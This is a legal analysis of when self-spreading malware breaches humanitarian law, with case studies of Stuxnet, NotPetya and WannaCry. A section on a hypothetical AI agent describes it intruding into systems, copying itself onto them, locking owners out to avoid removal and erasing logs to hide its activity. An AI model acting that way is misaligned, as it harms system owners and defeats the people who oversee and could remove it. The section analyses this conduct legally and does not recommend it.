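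The treaty's text does not settle the matter. The definition of a military objective lists "destruction, capture or neutralisation", which suggests that an attack may aim only to neutralise its target. But capture is on the same list, and Israel can reply that seizing property is not an attack. France's condition is a reasonable answer to Israel's point about electronic warfare, because a jammed radio works again as soon as the jamming stops, whereas a wiped computer must be repaired.

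### How many states are on each side?

In *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, a paper for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, Biggio and Kastelic (2026) found 24 states that mention "attack" in their published positions on cyberspace. They class six as restrictive, meaning these states require physical harm for an attack, and 12 as expansive. The other six mention the term without elaborating or say it needs further study.

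These totals are uncertain because some states' positions are ambiguous. The restrictive group includes the United Kingdom and Australia, which compare cyber operations with physical force but do not say whether disabling a computer without physically damaging it is comparable. It also includes New Zealand, which the CCDCOE page lists on the other side. New Zealand refers to "physical damage, including loss of functionality", equivalent to that caused by a physical attack, and people can read this either way. The United States says only that states should consider "kinetic or non-kinetic effects", among other factors.

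The expansive view leads among states that have taken a position, but most have not, so state practice is far from the virtual uniformity that custom requires. Schmitt (2022), in *International Humanitarian Law and the Conduct of Cyber Hostilities*, expected no new treaty or custom on cyber operations in the foreseeable future, which means that the law will change mainly through states' statements of their positions. The ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026) describes disabling systems without physically damaging them as one of the most important digital threats to civilians. It asks states to discuss what limits the law sets on such operations, which suggests that they do not yet agree.

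The two views can differ greatly in practice. In December 2015, hackers cut the electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine (Hamdan, Al-Rai and Khater, 2026, *Cyber Military Operations under International Humanitarian Law*). On the strict view, a similar wartime operation would be an attack only if it could be expected to injure people or break something.

### Is data an object?

Some malware deletes files but doesn't break or disable anything else. Whether this is an attack may depend on whether data is legally an "object". If it is, deleting data destroys an object, and the operation could be an attack even under the view that an attack requires damage to objects.

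Biggio and Kastelic count only 11 states that have addressed whether data is an object. Israel and Denmark say it is not, because objects are visible and tangible. Seven states, including France, Germany, Austria, Colombia and Costa Rica, say it is, and two want further study. The ICRC calls the question unresolved, but argues that denying essential civilian data, such as medical and tax records, the protection given to civilian objects would leave "an important protection gap".

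Biggio and Kastelic illustrate this with a wiper, a type of malware that deletes data. Armed forces release one against the power grid that supplies a military and a civilian data centre, expecting it to delete data but cause no physical damage. Under the expansive view, it is an indiscriminate attack if it spreads uncontrollably through military and civilian data. Under the restrictive view, it is not an attack, so the ban on indiscriminate attacks does not apply. The forces would still owe civilians "constant care", a duty that applies to all military operations. They should also still have to direct the operation at a military objective, since Article 48 of the protocol covers "operations", not only attacks.

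### One worm at four levels of harm

Suppose the radar program reaches a computer that a civilian clinic uses for its appointments. The least harmful version copies itself and nobody notices. A more harmful one slows the computer for ten minutes while it searches for other machines. A worse one corrupts the operating system, which a technician then has to reinstall. The worst makes a component overheat and burn out.

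| Harm to the clinic's computer | Physical damage only (Israel, Denmark) | Tallinn experts | Loss of function (ICRC, France) | Serious disruption (Italy, Pakistan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnoticed copying | No | No | No | No for Italy, arguable for Pakistan |
| Ten-minute slowdown | No | No | No | Probably not |
| Needs reinstallation | No | Divided | Yes | Yes, if the clinic is critical infrastructure |
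| Burnt-out component | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if more than minimal |

Views differ on the cases in between. If the computer stopped completely for ten minutes and then recovered by itself, Costa Rica would probably count that as an attack and France would not. If the worm permanently disabled the computer without physically harming any part of it, most of the Tallinn experts would call that damage, but Israel apparently would not.

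The effects test gives different results for the same reason. If the program forces a million civilian computers to reinstall their software, a state that counts only physical damage may see no civilian harm to weigh against the loss of the enemy's radars, while a state that counts loss of function sees a million damaged civilian objects and could well conclude that the program is indiscriminate by nature.

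Two features of self-spreading code narrow this gap. First, copying can itself disable a network. Millions of copies searching for new machines may generate so much traffic that nothing else gets through, even though every computer on the network is intact. The ICRC's definition covers networks as well as computers, so the spread could be an attack even if the code does nothing else. France would probably agree only if someone had to intervene to restore the service.

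The second is that rare accidents become likely when a worm disables enough machines. Suppose that one disabled civilian computer in 100,000 leads to an injury, perhaps because an ambulance goes to the wrong address. A worm that disables 300,000 computers would cause three injuries on average. If the accidents are independent, the chance that nobody is hurt is (1 − 1/100,000)^300,000, or about 5 percent. Its makers could reasonably expect injuries, which every state regards as relevant harm. Denmark, Norway, Switzerland and the United States, among others, say that foreseeable indirect effects count. Israel could more easily disagree, because it requires "adequate causal proximity" between the act and the harm. Even if the injuries count, three might not be excessive compared with the advantage of disabling an air-defence system.

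### An AI agent that only enters, copies and takes

Suppose an AI agent breaks into systems, copies itself onto them and sends their data back to its operators, without deleting or disabling anything. On nearly every view, this is not an attack, even if the agent enters thousands of civilian computers. Germany states that "the mere intrusion into foreign networks and the copying of data" is not an attack. Costa Rica says much the same, although its definition is otherwise one of the broadest, and France excludes general intelligence-gathering. Treating data as an object makes little difference, because the owner still has the data after the agent copies it. Pakistan is the main exception because it refers to confidentiality, but only for critical civilian infrastructure.

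Such an agent is probably not a weapon under Rule 103 either, since its operators neither intend nor use it to cause damage. It may even fall outside the Air Force instruction, which requires a review of programs meant to "deny, disrupt, degrade, destroy or manipulate" an adversary's information or systems. Losing control of where the agent goes would therefore not be enough to make it an indiscriminate weapon.

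That answer holds only if the agent does nothing more. If it locked the owners out to avoid removal, or used so much computing power that their systems failed, it would cause a loss of function. If it erased logs to hide its activity, states that treat data as an object could say it had destroyed one. Operators who could reasonably expect this behaviour would not be excused by having asked only for data, because Rule 92 depends on the harm that can reasonably be expected, not on what the operators want.

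## What do the Tallinn Manual, the ICRC and governments say about malware that spreads?

The Tallinn Manual's experts, the ICRC, the United States and Germany have taken similar positions on when malware that spreads would break the rules on indiscriminate weapons or attacks. They condemn malware that spreads harm to civilian systems in a way nobody can control, but none of them condemns malware merely for copying itself onto civilian computers.

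### The Tallinn Manual's rule

Rule 105 of the Tallinn Manual's second edition prohibits means and methods of cyber warfare that are indiscriminate by nature. The rule was Rule 43 in the first edition, the *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (Schmitt, 2013), and its aiming test and effects test come from Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I. The experts considered the rule customary law, both in wars between states and in wars involving armed groups. This gives some further support to the view that the effects test binds states that have not joined the protocol.

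The aiming test is easy to pass because the commentary allows imprecise malware. The test rules out only what the experts call "shots in the dark", meaning malware whose user cannot predict whether it will strike a military objective or a protected computer. A program that wipes every tenth machine it reaches would fail, but one designed to attack a single model of radar controller would probably pass even if it occasionally hits a similar model.

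To explain the effects test, the experts imagine malware that a state can aim at particular military networks. Once inside, it will "inevitably, and harmfully, spread into civilian networks", where the attacker cannot control it. This malware passes the aiming test but is still unlawful.

The harm must be the kind that counts as collateral damage under the proportionality rule. If the effects are harmless, or "merely inconvenient or annoying", it does not matter how far they spread or whether anyone can stop them. The experts give the example of "Stuxnet-like malware", named after the worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant and was discovered in 2010. Such malware may spread widely into civilian systems and still comply with the rule if it damages only specific enemy equipment.

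The experts specify what kind of harm counts but not how much is required. The harm probably has to be excessive, because the rule itself refers to effects limited "as required by the law of armed conflict", which includes proportionality. A strict reader could nonetheless take the experts' description as a ban on any worm that uncontrollably breaks even a few civilian computers.

The commentary narrows the ban further. A weapon does not break the rule if its effects become indiscriminate because of an "unforeseeable system malfunction or reconfiguration", provided the state properly reviewed the weapon beforehand. For example, an enemy technician might connect an isolated network to the internet on the night of the attack. The experts also say the effects test covers only effects that nobody can limit "in any circumstances". A worm that cannot tell one target from another could therefore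 be lawful if a state released it into a closed military network, where it would have little chance of reaching anything civilian.

Because the rule leaves so much room for lawful use, the experts "struggled" to think of a cyber weapon that would break it. They kept the rule because the technology was advancing quickly. They were in effect applying the permissive reading, which permits a weapon if it has one realistic kind of lawful use. That reading could permit even the worm in their own illustration, since its owner might also have a closed network to attack. It seems better to judge a worm by the uses a state builds it for. A worm built for an isolated air-defence network would then be lawful there, but a state could not justify a worm built for release on the internet by pointing out that such networks exist.

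The second edition of the Tallinn Manual kept the Stuxnet-like example. Both editions appeared before WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms that disabled computers around the world in May and June 2017, so neither edition applies the rule to them.

A third edition could change this. CCDCOE, which sponsors the manual, has launched a project to revise the rules and commentary in light of state practice. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Professor Philippa Webb and Harriet Moynihan contribute to Tallinn Manual* (2025), two of the institute's lawyers had contributed material on settling disputes by June 2025, so drafting was probably under way. But CCDCOE's *Tallinn Manual* page describes only the 2013 and 2017 editions, and no third edition seems to have appeared by November 2026, so the 2017 rule is still current.

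### Scenario 10, step by step

CCDCOE's *Scenario 10*, a worked example by the international lawyer Kubo Mačák, applies the rule to malware very similar to the radar program in the opening case.

A country called State A builds malware that copies itself through computer networks. On each machine, it looks for a particular programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer that several states use to automate the maintenance of military equipment. If it finds one, it slightly alters the maintenance process so that the machines damage the equipment they are supposed to service. If it does not, it tries to spread through any connected networks and then shuts down on that machine. In laboratory tests, an infected computer slows down significantly for a short time. State A expects no physical damage unless the controller is present.

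The malware counts as a weapon because it can physically destroy equipment. No treaty specifically bans any cyber capability, and nothing suggests that this malware would injure people, so its lawfulness depends on the general ban on indiscriminate weapons.

The malware appears to pass the aiming test because it is built to strike controllers that run military equipment, and such controllers are normally military objectives. It spreads through civilian and military computers alike before reaching them, but Mačák considers that under the effects test.

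The conclusion about aiming depends on who else uses the controller. The checklist at the end of the scenario includes how likely the malware is to reach the same controller in a non-military system. If haulage companies used it to service their lorries, the malware would wreck civilian vehicles as readily as army ones. The scenario does not address the possibility that some of the "several States" using the controller are not at war with State A. Destroying a neutral country's tanks would give State A no military advantage, so those tanks are not military objectives. The malware would need some way to identify whose equipment it had reached.

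The effects test is harder to pass because the malware affects civilian computers as well as its target, and State A does not fully control where it spreads. The result depends on whether the slowdown alone would amount to an attack on those computers. Mačák says it would not, as long as it causes users no more than inconvenience or annoyance. Normal use of the malware would then involve no attack on any civilian object, so the malware would not be indiscriminate by nature. A working kill switch would strengthen this conclusion, but the scenario does not require one.

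The malware would be indiscriminate, however, if its spread "would inevitably cause harm exceeding the threshold of attack" in civilian networks. States disagree about that threshold, so malware that forced civilians to reinstall their operating systems might be indiscriminate in France's view but not in Israel's.

The conclusion also relies heavily on the laboratory tests. Suppose State A infects 1,000 test computers and none crashes. At the 95 percent confidence level, the true crash rate could still be about 3 in 1,000, because a rate that high would produce no crashes in about 5 percent of such tests ((1 − 0.003)^1000 ≈ 0.05). At that rate, malware that reached a million computers would crash about 3,000. The real figure might be higher, since the laboratory probably won't have tested every kind of old hospital computer that the malware will reach.

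State A's malware is easier to defend than some other worms because it shuts itself down on each machine that lacks the controller. Without this feature, copies could remain active on civilian computers after the war ended, and State A would find it harder to show that it had limited the duration of the malware's effects.

### What the Red Cross said in 2019

In November 2019 the ICRC sent a position paper, *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations during Armed Conflicts*, to two UN groups studying how international law applies in cyberspace. The paper says the law prohibits the wartime use of cyber tools that "spread and cause damage indiscriminately". Under this wording, a tool must cause damage as well as spread to be prohibited. But the ICRC counts disabling a computer as an attack, so it would find damage in many cases where Israel or Denmark would not.

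The paper says that cyber tools are "not necessarily indiscriminate", even on the internet. It adds that many recent attacks known from public sources seem to have harmed only their intended targets. A technically precise operation can still be unlawful, for example if its malware disables one particular hospital and nothing else.

Some known tools, however, have spread by themselves and affected widely used systems indiscriminately. The ICRC observes that this did not happen by chance, because someone has to build self-propagation into a tool. A contagious disease used as a weapon spreads whether or not that is useful to the attacker, but a programmer can leave self-copying out or restrict it to certain networks. A state whose worm escapes will therefore find it hard to argue that spreading is inherent to software. But if engineers can choose whether and how a program spreads, lawyers have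 to examine each program and cannot condemn the whole class.

The paper says that IHL prohibits "the development of military cyber capabilities that would violate IHL", citing Rule 71 and Article 36 on weapons reviews. That goes further than either rule, because Rule 71 forbids only use and Article 36 requires only a review. It would make little sense to go on developing a weapon that had failed its review, but a ban on doing so has to be inferred from Article 36, which does not state one.

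### The Red Cross at the UN in July 2026

The UN discussions now take place in the Global Mechanism, a permanent forum on the security of information and communications technologies (ICTs). It held its first substantive session in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026, according to Digital Watch's *First substantive session of the UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity* (2026).

In the ICRC's statement to the session on 22 July, *Global Mechanism on ICTs* (2026), legal adviser Noa Schreuer repeated that IHL applies to wartime cyber operations, including those that use AI. She asked states to consider whether existing law protects people well enough against "increasingly autonomous ICT capabilities", or whether additional limits are needed. The ICRC explained why in a working paper issued the same month. Some AI tools can now carry out complex tasks at every stage of a cyber operation, from reconnaissance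 to the final effect, and both armed forces and civilian hackers are adopting them. The ICRC fears that this may increase the risk of indiscriminate attacks, civilian harm and uncontrolled escalation.

The 2019 paper dealt with tools that spread, while the two 2026 texts deal with tools that act with less human direction and don't mention self-spreading code. The working paper also refers to indiscriminate attacks, not indiscriminate weapons. Neither of the newer texts supports the claim that autonomous cyber tools are already illegal, since the ICRC leaves open whether existing law is adequate. The ICRC is more cautious here than in its paper on autonomous weapons, where it asks for a new prohibition.

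States agreed on a more general position in October 2024, when an international Red Cross conference in which all states take part adopted a resolution affirming that IHL protects civilians "against the risks arising from ICT activities". A more detailed document is forthcoming, following consultations with more than 100 states and other participants.

### The United States

*Cyber Operations* (2015), chapter 16 of the US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual, says in section 16.6 that a review of a cyber weapon would probably consider whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate. It gives the example of a destructive virus "programmed to spread and destroy uncontrollably within civilian internet systems", which would be prohibited on that ground.

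This is an easy case because the virus has no military target, so it would also fail the aiming test. The example is little help in judging a virus that seeks out a military target and damages some civilian computers on the way.

In an earlier submission to a UN expert group, from 2012–2013 and quoted in a footnote, the United States said more tentatively that a destructive virus that "could spread uncontrollably" in civilian systems "might" be inherently indiscriminate. But the earlier wording is also broader, because it includes a virus that could get out of control even if nobody programmed it to. The submission states as a general rule that weapons "whose effects cannot be controlled" are unlawful in themselves. The United States is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so this is good evidence that it accepts some version of the effects test and thinks the test can apply to software.

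Other parts of the chapter suggest that the United States would tolerate a good deal of harmless spreading. Temporary or reversible effects are a sign that an operation is not an attack, and a "minor, brief disruption of internet services" would generally not count in a proportionality assessment. A worm that only slowed civilian computers for a few minutes would probably be acceptable, although the manual says even operations below the level of an attack should not inconvenience civilians unnecessarily.

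The manual is also more permissive than most of the Tallinn experts about neutral countries. It says that a state at war may send information through a neutral country's public networks, apparently even if the information is a cyber weapon, provided it has no destructive effects there. But this passage concerns data in transit, and a worm that installs itself on a neutral country's computers does more than pass through them.

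All of this guidance is fairly old. The Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US military academy at West Point, pointed out in *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) that the July 2023 revision left the DoD manual's cyber chapter as it had been since December 2016.

### Germany and other governments

Germany's position paper on international law in cyberspace says that viruses designed to "spread their harmful effects uncontrollably" cannot properly distinguish between military and civilian systems, so the law prohibits their use. But it sees no breach of the principle of distinction when malware reaches many civilian systems but "damages only a specific military target". The second case is very close to the Tallinn Manual's example of Stuxnet-like malware.

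Germany describes using the first kind of virus as an indiscriminate attack but does not call the virus itself a banned weapon. In principle, a state could therefore keep such a virus as long as it did not release it where civilians would suffer. This may make little difference in practice, because the virus's design makes its use unlawful, and even a careful commander could do little to limit the harm to civilians outside a closed network. Germany also wants people with the right technical knowledge to assess possible indiscriminate effects throughout the planning of an operation.

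Other governments' definitions of an attack give a rough idea of which worms they would object to. France and Costa Rica would consider a worm that forced civilians to reinstall their systems to be spreading harm, but Denmark would do so only if injury or physical damage was likely to follow. It is not clear what the United Kingdom and Australia would conclude.

Russia and China are parties to Additional Protocol I. If they accept that IHL governs cyber operations in wartime, the effects test binds them by treaty, whatever they have said about malware. The African Union's common position on international law in cyberspace, adopted in 2024 and quoted in the ICRC's working paper, calls digital technologies "an indispensable part of the lives of human beings throughout the world". That view fits well with treating serious disruption as harm, but it does not settle which worms are unlawful.

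By October 2026, only 37 states had published their own views on international law in cyberspace, according to Khotcholava (2026) in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*. More than 150 of the UN's 193 members had not, though many of these are African states that share the African Union's position. The published positions come mostly from the Global North, according to the international lawyer Talita Dias in the University of Exeter's *New crucial guidance to empower nations to develop legal positions*. Agreement between the United States and Germany therefore falls far short of the widespread practice that would create a customary rule specifically about worms.

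### How far do they agree?

The four main statements have much in common, but some differences in their wording could matter to a reviewer.

| Source | What it condemns | Does it expressly allow harmless spread? | Legal category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmitt (Tallinn experts) | Malware whose harm will inevitably spread beyond control | Yes | Weapon or method |
| ICRC (2019) | Tools that spread and cause damage indiscriminately | No | Weapon or attack |
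| US Department of Defense | A virus programmed to spread and destroy uncontrollably in civilian systems | No | Weapon |
| Germany | Viruses designed to spread harm uncontrollably | Yes | Attack |

Suppose a state builds a worm for one military network and knows there is a one-in-three chance that it will escape and wipe civilian computers. In the Tallinn illustration, the escape is inevitable, and in the German and American examples, the malware is designed or programmed to cause the harm. Neither is true of this worm, but that doesn't make it lawful, because these are clear examples of unlawful malware, not a complete definition. The underlying test is whether the state can limit the worm's effects, and a state that expects to lose control one time in three probably cannot. The ICRC's wording and the older American submission fit this case better because they do not depend on what the programmer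 intended.

The agreement also carries less weight because the sources are not independent. Germany's paper cites the Tallinn Manual repeatedly, and Scenario 10 relies on the manual's commentary for its main steps. The ICRC had observers in the manual's 2013 expert group, whose members all worked at institutions in North America, Europe or Australia. The experts took much of their reasoning, including the phrase "shots in the dark", from a 2010 manual on air and missile warfare. Most of these texts therefore belong to a single line of thought among Western military lawyers. They are a good guide to how a NATO country would review a worm, but less reliable on what Russia, China or India would accept.

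The American statement of 2012–2013 about weapons "whose effects cannot be controlled" comes closest to banning spread itself. A lawyer could argue that copying is an effect, and that a worm nobody can recall is therefore unlawful even if it harms nothing. But that submission refers to a "destructive" virus, and the later manual treats brief disruption as generally too minor to count. Spread alone would become unlawful only if states treated the mere presence of foreign code on a civilian computer as harm, or agreed on a new rule. Pakistan's reference to the "integrity" of critical civilian infrastructure could support the first approach, though only for that infrastructure.

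## How would Stuxnet, NotPetya and WannaCry fare under the test?

Stuxnet, NotPetya and WannaCry are probably the worms that lawyers discuss most. Engineers have taken all three apart and published what they found, so the aiming test and the effects test can be applied to real code. This requires assuming that the state widely blamed for each worm was at war with the country it hit. For NotPetya that is close to the truth, because Russia and Ukraine had been fighting since 2014.

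### Stuxnet

Stuxnet attacked centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at the Natanz plant in Iran. American newspapers reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel were behind it. Jensen (2013) says in *Cyber Attacks* that the reports only confirmed what many people had assumed. Neither government has officially acknowledged the operation.

Stuxnet had two main versions. According to Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2017), someone had to install the early version by hand or carry it in on a USB stick, inside a file for Siemens engineering software. The 2009 version could copy itself across local networks and onto USB sticks. *Limiting Viral Spread* (Kaminska, Cristiano and Broeders, 2021) cites press reports that a recruited insider took the early version into the plant, and that the attackers later infected five outside contractors instead.

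Stuxnet infected any vulnerable Windows computer it reached, but it sabotaged equipment only if it found a particular model of Siemens controller attached to the right machinery. According to Kaminska and colleagues, the controller had to be running a specific type of frequency converter, a device that sets a motor's speed, at between 807 and 1,210 hertz. A motor fed straight from the mains runs at 50 or 60 hertz, so few ordinary factories would have matched by accident. The Natanz centrifuges had a nominal frequency of about 1,064 hertz (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010, *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*). When everything matched, Stuxnet spent 15 minutes driving the motors towards 1,410 hertz, close to the speed at which the rotors would fly apart. About a month later, it slowed them almost to a standstill.

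The makers also limited how the worm copied itself. The security company Symantec analysed the code and found that the worm deleted itself from a USB stick once the stick had infected three computers, and that it would not infect any more sticks after 24 June 2012. Langner adds that it never tried to infect computers at random internet addresses, only those on the same network or those that exchanged files by USB stick.

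Even so, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers in more than 155 countries by the end of September 2010. About 60 percent of the computers were in Iran. Langner thinks it likely that contractors spread the worm by carrying infected laptops to their other customers, whose networks were linked to company networks abroad. He says the popular story that a programming error let it escape from Natanz on an engineer's laptop is impossible, because an infected controller holds only the sabotage code and not the part that makes copies.

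Experts disagree about whether Stuxnet's makers intended it to spread beyond Natanz. Kaminska and colleagues consider the spread very probably unintentional. Langner thinks the attackers expected and accepted it, because each copy that could get online reported which computer it had infected. His evidence seems stronger, since anyone who built such a reporting system must at least have considered that the worm might turn up in unexpected places.

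It is also unclear how much control the makers kept. Langner says they could not call off the attack, because nothing in the worm could disable the sabotage code on a controller it had already infected. Kaminska and colleagues cite a view that the attackers probably could have deleted the worm from computers that were not targets, but chose not to. Both can be true, because the makers could send new instructions to infected Windows computers but not to the controllers. Iran's telecommunications provider blocked that link to computers in Iran in August 2010. The worm's expiry date stopped new infections but did not affect existing ones.

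The damage at Natanz is less certain than the number of infections. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, out of a peak of 8,692. Albright and colleagues judged in December 2010 that Stuxnet could have been the cause, but could not confirm that the plant used the frequency converters that the worm targeted. By February 2011 they believed that Stuxnet had destroyed the machines, according to Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011). These centrifuges normally failed at a rate of up to ten percent a year, so Iran could expect to lose as many as 870 annually even without Stuxnet. The worm may therefore have caused roughly an extra year's breakage. If it did, it infected about 100 computers for every centrifuge it broke.

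### Why lawyers tend to clear Stuxnet

Stuxnet passes the aiming test fairly easily, because its makers directed the sabotage at one kind of installation and built in a check to keep it there. It also seems to pass the effects test. Copies reached tens of thousands of civilian computers, but there are no reports that they damaged any equipment outside Natanz. The oil company Chevron, for example, found the worm on its systems and reported no damage. Jensen cites Jeremy Richmond, who concluded that Stuxnet's designers clearly intended to comply with the law of armed conflict. Richard Clarke, a former US counterterrorism chief, said the worm felt as if it had been "written by or governed by a team of Washington lawyers".

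Stuxnet's makers designed it to hide what it did, so an absence of reported damage would normally be weak evidence. The code is better evidence, because independent analysts have read it and it contains a narrow condition for causing harm. Another sabotage program, Fast16, shows how long hidden damage might go unnoticed. Paganini (2026), in *Fast16*, dates it to 2005, and researchers at the security company SentinelOne described it in April 2026. It spread automatically across networks and silently altered the results of high-precision calculations. An engineer who used a wrong result to design a machine might never have learned why the machine failed. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, considers Fast16 almost certainly state-sponsored and probably American, with Iran as the target. If it altered calculations for anyone who used the affected software, it would do much worse on the aiming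 test than Stuxnet.

The first of three main objections to clearing Stuxnet is that Natanz may not have been a military objective. Iran said the plant made fuel for civilian reactors, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspected it. If Iran was right, the attack was unlawful even though it damaged nothing else. But this is an objection to the choice of target, and it would also apply to an air strike on Natanz.

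A second objection is about Stuxnet's spread, which Jensen thinks at least raises the question of whether its makers took "constant care" to spare civilians. He says commanders must monitor a cyber tool and be ready to change course if it starts to affect civilians unlawfully, and that fear of discovery does not excuse a failure to monitor it. Stuxnet's makers did monitor it for as long as they could. But the duty of constant care governs how people conduct an operation, so breaching it would not make Stuxnet a banned weapon.

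Third, checking the equipment does not identify its owner. If another country had run the same machines with the same settings, Stuxnet would have broken those too. The risk seems small in practice, because an Iranian company made one of the two types of converter on the worm's list.

### NotPetya

NotPetya began to spread in Ukraine on 27 June 2017. The attackers had taken control of the update server for M.E.Doc, the most popular accounting program in the country, and used it to deliver malware disguised as an ordinary update. Almost any organisation that pays tax or does business in Ukraine, including multinational companies, might use M.E.Doc.

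Once inside a network, NotPetya moved to other computers by reusing login details it found and by exploiting a flaw in Windows, so it could reach even computers with every security update installed. Like Stuxnet, it spread through trusted networks rather than across the open internet. Kaminska and colleagues found that it had no mechanism for distinguishing between targets, so, unlike Stuxnet, it ran its destructive code wherever it could. It encrypted the part of the disk that a computer needs to start up and displayed a ransom demand, but paying did not help.

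The shipping company Maersk, one of many victims outside Ukraine, reported losing 49,000 laptops and 3,500 servers. Schmitt (2020) puts the global losses in the billions of dollars. The White House estimated them at about $10 billion in an assessment that Tom Bossert, President Trump's former homeland security adviser, later confirmed. In February 2018 Britain, the United States and several other governments blamed Russia for the attack. Russia denied responsibility.

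If NotPetya counts as an attack, it is hard to see how it could pass either test in the form the attackers released. They did not direct it at a specific military objective, because the users of an accounting program are overwhelmingly civilian, and they had no way to limit its effects. The harm also looks excessive, since there was little military advantage to weigh it against. In an article reported in CyberScoop's *Tallinn Manual author*, Schmitt and Biller wrote that some victims, such as power companies and airports, might have had military uses, but that there was no evidence that hitting them offered any military advantage.

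According to Kaminska and colleagues, the tampered accounting software collected the official number that identifies each organisation in Ukraine. They take this as a sign that the attackers intended a wide spread and wanted to know whom they had reached. This makes the attackers' position worse, because it also suggests that they could have distinguished ministries from businesses such as bakeries and spared the businesses.

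### WannaCry

WannaCry had appeared six weeks earlier, on 12 May 2017. It was real ransomware and demanded about $300 in bitcoin, though few people who paid got their files back. It searched the internet for computers with the same Windows flaw that NotPetya later exploited, and it infected more than 200,000 of them in about 150 countries. Estimates of the cost range from hundreds of millions to several billion dollars. In December 2017 the United States, Britain and other governments blamed North Korea, which denied it.

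WannaCry stopped largely by luck. Before encrypting anything, each copy tried to contact an unregistered web domain, and it shut down if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed the domain and registered it within hours, without knowing what this would do. Copies that could reach the domain then did no further harm, but files already encrypted stayed encrypted, and computers that could not reach the domain were still at risk.

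The domain would give a state only a weak defence of WannaCry, even if the state called it a kill switch and said it proved the effects were limited. The makers never registered the domain, so they had not prepared to use it. A common explanation is that they included the check to detect security researchers, whose test systems often answer every web request. The effects test depends on whether the user can limit the weapon, but a stranger limited WannaCry by accident after the damage had begun.

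WannaCry badly disrupted British hospitals, although nobody seems to have singled them out. The National Audit Office found that it had affected at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other health services. Some could not open patient records, and others shut down systems as a precaution. The health service identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at more than 19,000. Ambulances had to take some patients to hospitals further away. The government later estimated the cost to the NHS at £92 million.

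Researchers at Imperial College London compared hospital records and found no measurable rise in deaths at the infected trusts, but a small number of extra deaths would be hard to detect among so many patients. The comparison would also miss some patients whose treatment worked less well because it was delayed. The legal assessment depends on what the makers could expect beforehand, and anyone who releases a worm that encrypts computers at random should expect it to reach hospitals.

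If we assume North Korea and Britain were at war, WannaCry fails the aiming test more clearly than NotPetya, which at least began in Ukraine, the enemy's country. WannaCry's makers did not aim it at a country, let alone a military objective, and it seems close to what the Tallinn experts meant by a shot in the dark.

The Windows exploit in both worms came from the US National Security Agency. A group called the Shadow Brokers had published it in April 2017, and Paganini says that Fast16 also appeared in a Shadow Brokers leak. This is a general problem with cyber tools. Gisel and Olejnik observe in *The Potential Human Cost of Cyber Operations* that people can find a tool after its release, study it and use it again. Counting such reuse as an effect that nobody can limit would broaden the test considerably, because any cyber weapon would then fail it. Armies also lose rifles and rockets to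 people who misuse them, and lawyers do not usually treat this misuse as an effect of the weapons.

### How much depends on the definition of harm

The verdicts on NotPetya and WannaCry depend on what counts as an attack, which is disputed. Both worms left the hardware intact. Owners could reinstall their software, though they lost any files they had not backed up. A state such as Israel does not count this as an attack unless the worms' makers could expect it to lead to injury or physical damage.

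| Worm | If only physical damage counts | If loss of function counts |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | An attack, because it broke centrifuges. Passes both tests | Passes both tests |
| NotPetya | An attack only if injury or physical damage was foreseeable. If so, probably fails | Fails both tests as released |
| WannaCry | The same, but the danger to hospital patients makes foreseeable injury easier to show | Fails both tests |

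Under the narrow definition, Stuxnet, the most carefully aimed of the three, is the only one that is certainly an attack and therefore subject to the full targeting rules. A worm that disabled far more civilian computers could be exempt from most of those rules because it caused no physical damage. This strange result is a good reason to doubt the narrow definition, though it does not show that states have rejected it.

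### Was NotPetya a banned weapon or a banned use?

Soon after NotPetya spread, Schmitt and Biller argued that it was probably a war crime if Russia was responsible and if it qualified as an attack. According to CyberScoop, they thought it broke the bans on attacking civilian objects and on indiscriminate weapons. Biller said of such self-replicating malware, "You have no control," and pointed to NotPetya's spread to many other countries. They later argued that code is never a weapon, and on that view NotPetya could be unlawful only as a method of warfare.

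NotPetya could be called a banned use of a weapon, rather than a banned weapon, because the attackers chose to release it through accounting software. If a Ukrainian agent had released the same code inside an isolated Russian command network, it would have disabled only military computers. On the permissive reading, that possibility might be enough for NotPetya to pass the test. But WannaCry would pass for the same reason, since it could also encrypt a closed military network, so the permissive reading makes the test very weak.

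The case for calling NotPetya a banned weapon is that its design shows what it was for. Its makers combined destructive code that ran on any computer with a very effective means of spreading, and they prepared an entry route into thousands of civilian networks. Judged by that intended use, NotPetya was indiscriminate by nature. A careful commander could not have used it more discriminately without replacing the entry route or adding a check on the target.

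Much of the disagreement seems to be about what counts as "the weapon". NotPetya's disk-encrypting code is not indiscriminate by itself, since an operator could run it on a single enemy computer, but the complete package that the attackers released through M.E.Doc very probably is indiscriminate. Lawyers who review the complete package should condemn NotPetya as a weapon, while those who review only the destructive part will find a lawful weapon that somebody used unlawfully.

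### Can nature and use be separated?

Kaminska and colleagues argue that the distinction between a weapon's nature and its use "does not make sense" for automated cyber operations. Unlike a soldier who aims each shot, a worm finds its next victim by itself, so any discrimination between targets must already be in its code. In their view, the design therefore defines the use, and a lawyer has no reason to examine the two separately.

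They support this by comparing how Stuxnet and NotPetya got into systems, how they moved and what they did on arrival. They conclude that spreading automatically does not by itself make an operation indiscriminate, since both worms did so. They judge NotPetya indiscriminate because it spread and also could not distinguish between systems before doing harm. This part of the argument is convincing and consistent with the Tallinn Manual's treatment of Stuxnet-like malware.

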